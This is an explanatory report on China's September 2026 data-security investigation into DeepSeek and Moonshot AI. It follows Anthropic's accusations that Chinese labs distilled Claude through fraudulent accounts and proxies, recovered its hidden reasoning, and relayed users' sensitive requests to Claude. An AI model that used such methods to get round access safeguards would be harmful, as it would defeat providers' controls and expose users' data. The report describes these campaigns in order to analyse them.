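# Outcomes of China's September 2026 data-security investigation into DeepSeek and Moonshot AI

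## The companies, the regulator and the dispute over distillation before September 2026

In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, was investigating two Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, over user data that they may have sent to the American company Anthropic. All public knowledge of the investigation comes from one article based on unnamed sources, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The case was open and no penalty had been decided when Stan (2026) wrote about it on 22 September in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*. No finding or penalty was publicly known by early December, though the CAC may have imposed one without announcing it.

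The investigation grew out of a dispute over distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. For most of 2026 Anthropic, and later the White House, had been accusing Chinese developers of the practice. The dispute hardly involved Chinese users or their data until September.

### The companies and the regulator

Anthropic, based in San Francisco, develops the Claude models, which include Opus and the more powerful Fable. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in July, according to *Anthropic Fable, Moonshot K3, and AI’s growing ‘industrial distillation’ problem* (Nusca, 2026). Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, citing national security in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026). A Chinese developer with a working Claude account has therefore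 bypassed a ban, regardless of how it uses the model's answers.

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value in a single trading session, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later*, a study of the regulatory response. Data protection authorities abroad soon took an interest in the company, largely out of concern about data flowing into China, whereas the CAC is concerned about data leaving the country.

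Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, makes the Kimi models. It raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation above $20 billion, with Alibaba and Tencent among its backers, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). In the United States, the coding start-up Cursor used Kimi to help make its own coding agent, and the delivery company DoorDash uses it for simpler tasks. Price is part of Kimi's appeal. Kimi K3, the model at the centre of the July dispute, launched at $15 per million output tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill), compared with $50 for Claude Fable and $0.87 for DeepSeek's V4.

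The CAC licenses AI services for the Chinese market, polices data transfers abroad and can order a company to withdraw a product. As Stan points out, it can act without going to court. It can also summon a company to an official interview (*yuetan*), which is neither a court proceeding nor a penalty.

DeepSeek had come to the regulator's attention earlier in the year over other matters. On 30 April the CAC announced a campaign on AI applications covering data security and harmful content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application over data security* (2026). The CAC announced the results of the first phase on 6 July. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* (2026) lists DeepSeek alongside Huawei, Alibaba and Zhipu. The campaign began more than four months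 before Anthropic's September report, and nothing published connects the two.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. The developer writes or generates a large set of prompts in the area it wants to improve, such as fixing faulty code, then sends them to the teacher and records the answers. It then trains the student to predict each answer from its prompt, piece by piece, adjusting the student's parameters wherever the prediction differs from the recorded answer. After training on enough examples, the student answers much as the teacher would, including on prompts that were not in the set.

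A company that owns both models can train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word, for instance 90% for one word and 8% for another. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes this version of distillation. The probabilities give the student more to learn from than finished text does, because they show which other words were plausible. An outsider who reaches a model over the internet usually gets only finished text, and so has reason to look for more informative data.

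The obvious candidate is the teacher model's reasoning, the steps it takes to reach an answer. Anthropic says DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step, and that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric. These grades can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts rather than by copying text. Anthropic also counts this as distillation, in a looser sense of the word.

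AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and Anthropic itself calls the method legitimate. Some companies also train openly on a rival's output. Fortune reported in July that the American laboratory Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Unlike in the disputed cases, Thinking Machines had permission, since Moonshot publishes its Kimi models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for others to download and use.

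Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude's output to build competing models, partly because distillation lets a competitor acquire, for a fraction of the time and money, abilities that Anthropic paid to develop. Anthropic also argues that a distilled model is unlikely to inherit the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with, say, a biological weapon, a concern that applies to careless distillers in any country. Finally, Anthropic supports American export controls on advanced chips and believes distillation helps Chinese laboratories offset them.

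Breaking a company's terms of service is primarily a matter of contract, but the alleged means of access make the accusations more serious. Anthropic objects to what it calls "illicit distillation", meaning covert, industrial-scale extraction without authorisation, typically through fraudulent accounts. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, objected in May to the related phrase "distillation attacks". According to bayesiansapien's summary in *The Distillation Panic* (2026), his essay argues that the phrase conflates a standard technique that every laboratory uses with abuses such as false identities and jailbreaking (tricking a model out of its restrictions). Lambert worried that laws aimed at the abuses would hurt American companies that build on Chinese models. The distinction seems right, and it helps in reading the accusations below, because using false accounts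 would be improper whatever one thinks of distillation.

Those accounts come from a grey market that serves many people besides AI laboratories. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes this market, drawing on a profile by Zilan Qian for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Suppliers register Claude accounts in bulk, using foreign telephone numbers and forged identity papers. Proxy services known as "transfer stations" pass along requests from students, programmers and hobbyists in China, who may pay 70 to 90% less than the official price. The services can charge so little partly because they collect free sign-up credits, and partly because they sell logs of their customers' requests and Claude's answers to model makers, who can then obtain Claude's output without sending it any requests themselves.

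### How relaying differs

Relaying means forwarding a user's request to another company's model and returning that model's answer as one's own. For example, when someone types a question into Kimi, Moonshot's server might send it to Claude instead of running Kimi, then display Claude's reply under the Kimi name. Moonshot and DeepSeek both did this, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the report of 10 September that set off the CAC's investigation.

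Distillation and relaying expose different people. In February, Anthropic gave examples of prompts typical of distillation, including one that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and give insights grounded in real data. A laboratory can send thousands of variations on such a prompt without disclosing anything about anyone. Only the answers matter in that traffic. They come from a foreign model, and its owner is the party with a grievance. In relaying, the request also matters because it contains whatever the user typed or attached, which might be a company's source code, a personal file or a working password. All of it goes to a foreign company that the user never knowingly dealt with.

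A company can relay and distill with a single request by showing the user Claude's answer and saving a copy for training. It can also run stored conversations through Claude later, only to produce training material, without showing the user the result. This is not strictly relaying, but it still sends the user's data outside the company.

A Chinese regulator is concerned mainly with the data that relaying sends abroad. China restricts the transfer of certain data out of the country, and a company could break those rules by relaying even if officials in Beijing had no objection to distillation.

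### February: DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each made up of a request and its answer.

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | What Anthropic based the attribution on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | request metadata that led to particular researchers |
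| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | use of software tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision | request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and the coordination of tools | metadata and infrastructure, checked against the company's public product plans |

DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the traffic. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary use.

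Anthropic published its conclusions and described the kinds of evidence behind them, but it did not publish the logs, so outsiders could not check the attribution. It was also the injured party and used the same post to argue for export controls. But metadata that leads to individual employees is fairly specific evidence, and Anthropic said that industry partners had in some cases seen the same actors on their own platforms. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that month that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and harvested its models' output. The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data* notes that Google reported similar attempts. These companies share Anthropic's commercial interest, but each was reporting on its own systems. None of the three Chinese laboratories had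 replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

### June: Alibaba

The US government took up the matter in April, when the State Department ordered its diplomats, in a cable that named Moonshot among others, to alert other countries to the alleged theft (Acharya and Chiacu, 2026, *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says*). Two House committee chairmen opened a joint inquiry the same month.

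In late June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to American lawmakers, alleging that operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, had generated 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That is well over the February total for all three laboratories combined, and Anthropic called it the largest distillation attack it knew of. Anthropic urged the government to penalise such conduct and pointed out that Alibaba is listed in New York and answers to American regulators.

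Uren doubted much would follow. Washington had recently held off on adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, a Commerce Department trade blacklist, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Uren also thought the grey market would adapt to anything short of an outright ban.

### July: the White House and Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, on 16 July and described it as the largest open-weight model in the world. The company said it still trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

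Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He described an internal Moonshot platform that switched between several means of access to avoid detection, and also accused the company of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and of adding Moonshot to the Entity List. The Commerce Department was already investigating Chinese companies' access to American chips, though talk of listing Moonshot was preliminary, The Information reported.

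The administration avoided condemning distillation itself. Kratsios called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but objected to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) interprets this as an attempt to act against Chinese companies while sparing the open models that many American businesses rely on. Lambert had wanted the same distinction in principle.

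Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, noted at the time that Kratsios gave no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, collected the arguments of several AI experts who objected publicly the next day. One argument was that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, so training on it cannot be theft of intellectual property. That is a fair answer to the charge of theft, but it does not answer a complaint about broken terms of service or false accounts.

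The other argument was about timing. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, pointed out that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July (a day earlier than the date usually given), and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. A model of that size does take longer than two weeks to build, but the time between the releases was somewhat longer than Xian allowed. Anthropic had first released Fable in June, and 1 July was when it returned after the US government had it withdrawn over security concerns. Developers can also add distilled data late, after the long first stage of training. Researchers disagreed about whether the dates left room for this, and the dates alone probably cannot settle the matter.

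Anthropic's September account does little to support the July charge. Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, but said the campaigns it had found targeted its Opus models. The only laboratory it described as trying to distil Fable was Zhipu, another Chinese company. Kratsios may have had other information, but the White House has not published any.

American developers also faced a broader complaint of inconsistency, because they had trained their own models largely on material gathered from the open internet. Their critics, some of them in court, say they did so almost entirely without consent or payment. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* discusses the charge against Moonshot alongside those lawsuits and treats the ownership of AI systems' inputs and outputs as unsettled.

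### Beijing's reply

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "entirely unfounded". The Ministry of Commerce gave a fuller answer on 27 July, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the same day under the title *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The ministry said the American charges had no evidence or legal basis and amounted to a double standard. Like Xian, it pointed to the short interval between the American and Chinese releases. It added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. It promised to take "all measures necessary" against any action that substantially harmed China's interests.

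As CSET observes, the ministry was denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that companies in both countries do it all the time. The second claim weakens the first without strictly contradicting it, because if the practice is that common, there is little reason to think that Chinese companies alone would have abstained. The example of Thinking Machines and Kimi gives some support to the ministry's claim about American companies, though Moonshot had chosen to give that model away.

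The ministry was defending Chinese companies against a foreign government over trade and intellectual property. It did not have to consider whether those companies had wronged their own users, because nobody publicly accused them of that until Anthropic did on 10 September.

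## Anthropic's report of 10 September 2026 and Beijing's rejection of the distillation charge

Anthropic made its accusation in the last dozen pages of a long report on the misuse of Claude. The report covers operations that Anthropic's threat intelligence team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from Russian espionage to a network of fake dating apps. Much of the closing chapter, on distillation, repeats the complaints of February and June with larger numbers, but it adds the claim that people who thought they were using a Chinese model had been sending their questions and files to an American company.

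### The seven companies

Anthropic attributed the campaigns "with high confidence" to seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them. The daily averages below are those totals divided by the number of days covered, with May to July counted as 92 days.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day | Alleged use of its own customers' requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million | none alleged |
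| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 | relayed to Claude, whose answers customers received |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 | relayed to Claude, whose answers customers received |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 | none alleged |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 | saved, then run through Claude for training |
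| MiniMax | no total | no dates | unknown | none alleged |
| SenseTime | no total | no dates | unknown | none alleged |

The totals add up to roughly 190 million exchanges, as Stan points out, and Alibaba accounts for about four fifths of them. At the peak of its campaign, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic says the answers helped train three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. The new total covers some of the same period as the 28.8 million exchanges Anthropic reported to American lawmakers in June, so the two figures cannot be added.

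The companies are hard to rank because their totals cover very different periods. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek reached it in two weeks, at more than three times Moonshot's average daily rate. Anthropic gives no figure for DeepSeek outside those two weeks, which may have been exceptional. Even so, DeepSeek's total is about 80 times the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic attributed to it in February. Earlier in the year, Anthropic strengthened its systems for recognising distillation, so some of the increase may come from better detection.

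The totals for MiniMax and SenseTime are probably missing because of how the two companies obtained their material. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax ran a proxy service through a shell company that did not disclose its owner. The service sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and apparently existed to collect the data that passed through it. In both cases the requests came from real customers of an intermediary, so Anthropic would have had trouble telling which requests ended up in a training set.

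### Which companies relayed their customers' requests

Only Moonshot and DeepSeek stand accused of relaying their customers' requests.

Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests in one ten-day period, the vast majority of them to Claude's Opus models. It says the requests came through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account therefore averaged between five and six requests a day, which is no more than an ordinary customer might send. Alibaba's accounts, by comparison, averaged around 800 a day each at the peak of its campaign.

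The 300,000 relayed requests are a separate count from Moonshot's 23 million exchanges, but some coverage conflated them. The day after the report appeared, a Chinese financial site carried 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026), which describes the relaying and then gives the 5,380 accounts and the 23 million exchanges in a single sentence. A reader could easily conclude that Moonshot had relayed 23 million requests. At 30,000 a day, the relayed requests would be about 12% of Moonshot's average daily traffic to Claude if the ten days fell between May and July and Anthropic counts each relayed request as one exchange. Anthropic confirms neither. The total could also be higher than 300,000, because Anthropic presents the ten days as one instance of the practice.

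Moonshot also saved at least some of the relayed exchanges for training, according to Anthropic. Anthropic normally hides Claude's full reasoning from customers, partly to make distillation harder, but Moonshot found a way to recover it from the saved exchanges. Anthropic says it is introducing new defences against the method, which DeepSeek also used.

DeepSeek relayed requests more selectively, according to Anthropic. It picked out requests that arrived through coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, then forwarded those of selected users to Opus. These tools let a model read files, change code and run commands on a programmer's computer, so a request may contain much more than the programmer typed. Claude Code is Anthropic's product, but programmers can connect it to other companies' models. If Anthropic's account is right, some people who had connected it to DeepSeek's model had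 their requests handled by Opus instead. Anthropic does not say how many of the 12.1 million exchanges came from customers in this way, and it describes no relaying from DeepSeek's chat app.

Xiaomi treated users of its MiMo models slightly differently, answering them with its own model, saving the whole session and later running it through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic found no indication that Xiaomi's users received Claude's answers. It suspects that Xiaomi offered and then extended a free trial of one model to gather sessions from developers abroad. Most of the traffic to Claude began just as the trial was ending, which fits that suspicion but does not prove what Xiaomi intended.

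Press accounts disagree about how many companies misused their customers' data, partly because Anthropic's summary groups Xiaomi with DeepSeek and Moonshot, stating that all three fed conversations with their users into Claude. The Chinese business magazine Caixin repeated this accurately on 12 September in *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), whose headline says that Chinese models leaked Chinese users' data to Anthropic's. Stan overstated the claim by writing that all seven companies had relayed customer requests. Anthropic does not say this about Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax or SenseTime.

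The MiniMax and SenseTime cases do raise a privacy problem, but the data went in the opposite direction, to Chinese laboratories. People who reached Claude through an intermediary expected Claude to process their words but did not expect one of these laboratories to obtain a copy.

Relaying also affects how far people can trust a model's reputation. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) observes in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that a customer who received Claude's answer under the Kimi name was partly judging Claude. 林 adds that how much Moonshot relied on Claude depends on the share of its service that it relayed, which nobody outside the company knows.

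### What the requests contained

Anthropic described five cases in which Moonshot or DeepSeek had relayed sensitive material. It named none of the users.

The most striking case involves a Kimi user whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. The user loaded surveillance data about one person from a closed-circuit television archive and asked Kimi whether that person was behaving abnormally. The data included video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities, a major state-owned enterprise, and institutes affiliated with China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned defence electronics group. The cameras' location and coverage might well interest a foreign intelligence service as much as the person under surveillance.

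Moonshot also relayed the work of an engineer who was using Kimi to build an internal system for a major state-owned enterprise. The requests revealed internal code and live credentials from several large Chinese companies, including well-known technology companies. Anyone who obtains live credentials, such as passwords or keys, may be able to get into a system until the owner changes them. Anthropic does not explain how it established that the credentials were live, though the conversations may have made it clear.

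An employee of a Chinese technology company used what appeared to be DeepSeek's model to analyse internal documents that set out the full specifications, organisational structure and strategic objectives of a flagship AI programme. If the account is accurate, DeepSeek passed the company's AI plans to an American AI company.

DeepSeek also relayed requests from engineers building a case management system for a city's Public Security Bureau, the local police. The engineers had made a tool that uses citizens' national ID numbers to compare their movements with police records. Anthropic's description does not make clear whether the requests contained real people's records or only the code for handling them. Code alone would still show an outsider how the police monitor people, but it would be a much smaller leak.

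In the fifth case, an IT operator was handling data from a government agency associated with the Russian Ministry of Defence, and the requests that DeepSeek relayed exposed live credentials for a government database.

The Xiaomi material contained names, contact details, corporate data and other sensitive information from hundreds of users writing in at least a dozen languages. Many had reached Xiaomi's models through routing services, which offer several companies' models in one place and are popular in the United States and Europe. Anthropic had no indication that the material included Americans' data.

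Anthropic chose these examples from a very large number of requests and did not say how common such material was. If true, the examples show that serious leaks happened, but they are not enough to estimate the total damage.

The examples also show that Anthropic's staff or automated systems examined the requests it received, since the company could not otherwise have described the Chengdu cameras or the AI programme's objectives. Anthropic says of the report's cases in general that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". It does not say whether that intelligence included any of the relayed Chinese material.

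### The evidence

Anthropic had records of the requests it received, Claude's answers and details of the accounts. It had no comparable view of Moonshot's or DeepSeek's servers, or of what their customers saw. Some parts of the accusation are therefore much better supported than others.

Anthropic could observe directly that surveillance data, source code and credentials were reaching Claude through accounts it considered fraudulent, but it had to infer which company had sent them. In February it outlined its evidence against each company. In the September chapter it says only in general terms that it uses metadata and irregular activity to trace proxy accounts to an organisation. An account alone does not identify the company behind it, since Anthropic found that some of the accounts serving Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

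Anthropic also had to infer that customers received Claude's answers, and it does not explain how. The conversations may have shown this, because a chat service usually sends the earlier part of a conversation with each new message, and a follow-up question about something Claude had just written would suggest that the customer had read it. Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion about Xiaomi, so it probably looked for this kind of evidence instead of assuming in every case that customers received the answers.

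The basis for Anthropic's claim about DeepSeek's selection of users is harder to explain, because DeepSeek would have selected them on its own systems. SenseTime had used Claude to write its distillation software, which let Anthropic see the software directly. Anthropic does not say whether DeepSeek did the same.

Outsiders can check very little of Anthropic's account of the distillation campaigns. Anthropic released no logs, and it gave no list of web domains or network addresses that other investigators could look up, as it did in its chapter on the fake dating apps. It also withheld the users' names, so the affected companies cannot readily confirm the examples, although whoever uploaded the Chengdu surveillance data would presumably recognise the description.

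Anthropic is also inconsistent about what customers knew. For DeepSeek, it uses "likely" in one place and "almost certainly" in another. It writes that Moonshot forwarded requests "silently" and that the engineer at the state-owned enterprise "had no way of knowing", but it also concedes that it does not know whether Moonshot notified its customers. The concession is more reliable, because Anthropic could not see every notice or contract that Moonshot had given its customers. A general clause about outside service providers in those documents would weaken the charge of secrecy, though few customers would take it to mean that Claude was answering in Kimi's place.

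Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter because Moonshot and DeepSeek compete with it at much lower prices, and the report gives their customers a reason to leave. 林 reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, told Bloomberg that unauthorised distillation may let competitors charge less, but acknowledged that Anthropic uses distillation to improve its own models. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not respond to a request sent outside office hours.

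On the other hand, parts of the report embarrass Anthropic. The company bans Chinese companies from using Claude, yet it admitted that they obtained about 190 million exchanges. It also disclosed that it had received other people's military and commercial secrets, which a company concerned only with its image might have kept quiet. The report's detailed examples and the distinction it drew in Xiaomi's favour make outright invention unlikely. A mistake in attribution or an overstatement of what customers were told is more plausible.

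### The American advisory of 8 September

On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report appeared, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the distillation charge in a joint advisory. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the advisory in detail. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which is Zhipu's name outside China. Anthropic's report names the same companies except StepFun, and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime.

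The agencies alleged that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes them calling distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also said the $5.6 million training cost that helped make DeepSeek famous was misleading because it left out the cost of data acquired through distillation.

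The agencies discussed DeepSeek at the greatest length. They linked its campaign to the training of R1 and another model, V3, and listed several versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT, as well as Grok 4, among its targets. Many of those models came out after the original R1 was released in January 2025, so they could have contributed only to later versions or later models.

The charge against Moonshot is difficult to reconcile with Anthropic's report. Two days before the report, the agencies alleged that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). The White House had made the same accusation in July. Anthropic attributed the only attempt to extract data from Fable to Zhipu, which gave up when the model's safeguards interfered. Moonshot could have bought transcripts of other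 people's conversations with Fable, which Anthropic's records would not show as a Moonshot campaign, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

The advisory is also not fully independent support for Anthropic. Some of its details about MiniMax and DeepSeek had already appeared in Anthropic's February accusation, and Caixin Global describes OpenAI and Anthropic as strong backers of the government's inquiry. The agencies probably added information of their own, especially about other companies' models, but where the advisory and Anthropic agree, both may be drawing on the same records.

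The agencies were cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly stresses that being aware of the campaigns is not the same as directing them. SecureWorld adds that the agencies offered no direct evidence of state coordination. CyberScoop reads more into the advisory, describing a practice that China's leaders tacitly encourage.

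The agencies recommended that American companies share information about suspicious accounts and quietly give suspected distillers worse answers. The Next Web objects that a customer wrongly suspected would have no way to find out. If Anthropic is right about relaying, some of the worse answers would also go to Kimi and DeepSeek customers who had no part in any distillation. The agencies complained about the loss of American technology, and none of these three reports on the advisory mentions harm to Chinese users.

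### Beijing's replies

Chinese officials answered the advisory within a day. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the embassy in Washington, dismissed it as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. At the foreign ministry's regular briefing on 9 September, spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's AI progress to self-reliance, openness and cooperation. Sputnik's *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026) reports that Mao also urged Washington to stop making false accusations and to respect the understandings between the two countries' presidents.

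The Ministry of Commerce replied at greater length the same day. It said the allegations had "neither a factual nor a legal basis", according to the translation published by the China newsletter Sinocism, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). As in July, the ministry denied the charge while defending the practice. It described distillation as a neutral technique that is especially useful to developing countries, and said American companies' own research reports disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models.

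The ministry also raised new objections. It said the involvement of security agencies tied the interests of particular companies and investors to national security. It accused some American AI companies of abusing their market position by putting unfair terms in their user agreements, "such as broad geographic restrictions", and suspected Washington of trying to support those terms. The ministry named no company, but Anthropic's ban on sales to Chinese companies fits the description.

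This answer was stronger than the ministry's July argument about release dates, because the American complaint depends heavily on those terms. Without the geographic ban, Chinese companies would have less need for false accounts. They would still have to comply with Anthropic's rule against using Claude to build competing models, and the ministry's objection does not excuse the stolen credit cards or credentials that Anthropic says the proxy services use.

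The objection also conflicts with China's interest in keeping data at home, because more Chinese data would go to the United States, openly and by contract, if Chinese companies could use Claude freely. The commerce ministry treated access to American models as a fair-trade issue and did not discuss what Chinese users might be sending to those models.

The ministry ended its statement by saying that China was willing to discuss AI in the intergovernmental dialogue that the two presidents had agreed to hold. But it threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI companies. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) carried this warning to readers abroad.

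None of these replies addressed user data, since Anthropic did not publish its report until the next day. Neither ministry appears to have publicly answered the relaying charge afterwards. When Caixin reported that charge on 12 September, it printed a denial from the commerce ministry under the headline, but the denial concerned the American government's complaint about distillation.

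## What the regulator did in September 2026

On Tuesday 22 September, Jing Yang and Qianer Liu reported in The Information that the CAC was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. This was the first sign that anyone in Beijing had taken up the relaying charge. Yang and Liu cited "people with knowledge of the matter", who could be officials, company employees or people either group had confided in. The details of what the regulator did come from their article, Yang's post about it on X, and other outlets that repeated the story.

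### From seven companies to two

According to Yang's post, which Stan quotes, the CAC summoned all seven companies in Anthropic's report and then "quickly zeroed in" on DeepSeek and Moonshot. *中国がDeepSeek・Kimiのを調査か* (三村, 2026), published on a Japanese security site, also reports that officials heard from people at all seven companies first. Gizmodo's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (Dellinger, 2026) reports less specifically that the regulator called in several executives from leading Chinese laboratories. Starting with all seven was reasonable, since early coverage such as The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* blurred the difference between relaying and the other charges.

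Officials then visited the offices of DeepSeek and Moonshot and questioned executives and other employees. Sputnik reported that the visits were meant to assess how serious the leak was.

It is unclear how formal the summonses were. The English word "summoned" could describe an official interview (yuetan) or a request to come in and explain. Sputnik's Chinese text uses the word yuetan, but for the questioning of executives and staff at the two companies. Sputnik was also retelling a Western report, so the word may be the translator's choice.

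No account gives the date the CAC's investigation began. Every account attributes it to Anthropic's report. If that is right, the investigation began no earlier than 10 September, and the summonses, the narrowing to two companies and the office visits all took place within about twelve days. Officials were therefore probably still at an early stage when the story came out. Dellinger writes that the investigation began just as Washington was preparing to host Xi Jinping, but it may have begun up to twelve days before the article that revealed it.

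It is also unclear whether the CAC cleared the other five companies (Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax, Xiaomi and SenseTime) or only put them aside while it dealt with more urgent cases. Rahmoune (2026), in *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête*, reports that other AI companies were starting their own audits. That would be a sensible precaution for any developer whose engineers had used Claude, whether or not the regulator had asked for one.

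### What the officials wanted to establish

Sputnik describes a fear that DeepSeek and Moonshot had exposed sensitive military, police and corporate data to the United States, and broken Chinese data-security rules, by passing data through an American-owned AI system. The Israeli news site ynet, in *סערה בסין* (2026), describes the purpose more neutrally as finding out how the information reached Claude and whether the companies broke China's data-transfer laws.

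The accounts differ slightly on whether the CAC already believed that a leak had occurred. The Information's headline refers to "potential" leaks, and Stan writes of data that "may have reached" Anthropic. In Sputnik's version, officials were judging how serious a leak was, so they had presumably accepted that there was one. The difference may just be loose wording, and Sputnik's phrase does not amount to a finding against either company.

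The three kinds of data that reportedly concerned the CAC closely match the examples in Anthropic's report. An attentive reader of that report would already have known everything in the CAC's reported concern. The officials may have learned more from their interviews, but if so, nobody has reported it.

To judge how serious the leak was, the officials needed to know how many requests had left China, who had sent them and what they contained. Moonshot and DeepSeek should have had much better information on this than Anthropic's few published examples provided. A service that forwards a customer's request has to keep track of who sent it, at least until it returns the answer. If Moonshot still had the relayed exchanges it had allegedly saved for training, officials could have read exactly what Claude received. This may be why they went to the offices in person, although the accounts mention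 only interviews, not inspections of servers or files.

The companies' own records would also help establish the scale of the problem, which several outlets exaggerated. Dellinger presents Anthropic's totals for Moonshot and DeepSeek as user inputs that the companies had sent to Claude. The Ukrainian site 24 Канал repeats this in *Китай почав розслідування проти DeepSeek і Moonshot AI* (2026). ynet rightly warns that the combined 35 million is not a count of users' queries, since most of the activity Anthropic describes was aimed at training. Anthropic published no count of relayed requests for DeepSeek, so even a rough estimate of DeepSeek's leak would have to come from DeepSeek itself.

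Dellinger quotes Anthropic's view that relaying was "likely inconsistent with privacy laws and the labs' own terms of service", and suggests that the CAC may agree. Whether or not it does, an allegation that police and military material had gone to an American company would have been enough reason for the CAC to start asking questions.

### Why DeepSeek and Moonshot

Yang attributes the CAC's choice of companies to the examples in Anthropic's report. Her post does not make clear whether her sources told her this or she inferred it. Either way, the explanation can be tested against the companies the CAC passed over, especially Alibaba and Xiaomi.

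Alibaba's total was over six times Moonshot's and about twelve times DeepSeek's. Alibaba's campaign targeted the step-by-step reasoning of Opus 4.6 and 4.7, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). A regulator that wanted to stop distillation would surely have begun with Alibaba.

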